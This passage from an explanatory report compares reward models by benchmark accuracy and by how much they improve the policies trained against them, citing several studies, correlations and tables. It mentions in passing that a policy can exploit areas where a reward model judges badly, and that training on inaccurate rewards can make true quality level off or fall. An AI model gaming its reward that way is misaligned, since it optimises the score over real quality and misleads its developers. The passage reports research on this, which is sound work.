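| OffsetBias, 8B | 64 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 61 | 1189 |
| None (Llama 3.1 8B before training) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork 2024, 8B | 61 | 1176 |
| Skywork 2024, 27B | 56 | 1173 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 63 | 1173 |
| Nemotron, 340B | 61 | 1172 |

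Four of the nine reward models, including the largest, failed to improve the policy. The best raised the policy's score by 38 points, which means the trained policy would win about 55% of votes against the original. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so many adjacent scores in the table are effectively tied.

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with how much the policy improved. The Skywork and Nemotron models scored 92% or more but left the policy no better than before, while OffsetBias, which scored 89%, improved it by 22 points.

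Accuracy on a more suitable test, PPE's human votes, was the best predictor of the policies' Arena scores that Frick and colleagues found. Its correlation with those scores was 0.77, and it did better than measures of confidence and of how well a reward model ranks whole language models. The correlation rose to 0.80 when each reward model's weakest categories counted for more, perhaps because a policy can exploit any area where the reward model judges badly.

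The correlation of 0.77 comes from only nine reward models, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers chose the best of many measures. The votes in the test and the votes on the policies came from the same website, which favors the human-vote measure. The training method also used the reward models only to rank answers, so low variance in their rewards could not have slowed it down.

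Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-N sampling. Each model picked the answer it scored highest out of 16 for questions about math, coding, facts and other subjects. The models' average results had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. The benchmark's factual section was the best single predictor of these results, probably because spotting false claims helps with almost every task.

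Reward-model accuracy was less consistently related to policy performance in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B, which initially averaged 54.1 over nine benchmarks, against 17 reward models. The weakest reward models gave poor results, but those with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised the policy's average to about 60. Above a moderate level, higher accuracy made almost no difference on these benchmarks.

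The results got much worse when the reward model and the policy started from different models. Reward models built on Meta's Llama chat model scored well on RewardBench 2 but often failed to improve the Tulu policy, even though both descend from the same raw Llama model. Training the reward model on prompts unlike those used to train the policy also hurt. Other benchmarks also failed to predict these drops. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own base model and prompts instead of downloading the finished model.

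### The case for accuracy as a measure

Accuracy is the right goal for best-of-N sampling, which uses only the order of the scores, and Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. In reinforcement learning, the variance of the scores also matters because it affects how fast the policy improves, while accuracy affects whether higher scores reflect real improvement. In their main experiment, less accurate reward models with high variance improved the policy more than the true reward did over the first few training passes, but with longer training the policy's true quality leveled off sooner and could fall. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also typically changed less to reach a given quality.

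Large differences in accuracy can matter even where small ones don't, as Liu and colleagues' full policy-training results for two policies and four reward models show. The last two columns give averages over four chat benchmarks, on which the policies scored 33.2 (Llama) and 40.0 (Qwen) before this training.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Average of seven tests | Llama 3.1 8B policy | Qwen2.5 7B policy |
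|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 2024, 8B | 93.1 | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Skywork 2024, 27B | 94.3 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| V2, Qwen3 4B | 93.4 | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 96.4 | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The average over seven tests ranks the reward models in the same order as both policies' results do. RewardBench alone ranks the 27-billion-parameter model above the 4-billion-parameter V2 model, even though the V2 model produced better policies. This supports judging a reward model by several varied tests.

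The Qwen policy did best with a reward model built on Llama, so using different base models for the policy and reward model doesn't always cause the harm that Malik and colleagues found. The studies also used different benchmarks. Malik and colleagues mostly measured skills such as math and factual knowledge, whereas Liu and colleagues measured the quality of chat replies, which a reward model trained on preferences may improve more easily.

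Four reward models from one team are still a small sample, and the two POLAR models had nearly equal accuracy but produced policies of different quality. Some researchers now report both accuracy and policy quality. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that samples many possible scores for each answer to reflect disagreement between people. On five benchmarks, it matched or beat comparable models trained on the same data. It also improved the policies trained against it.
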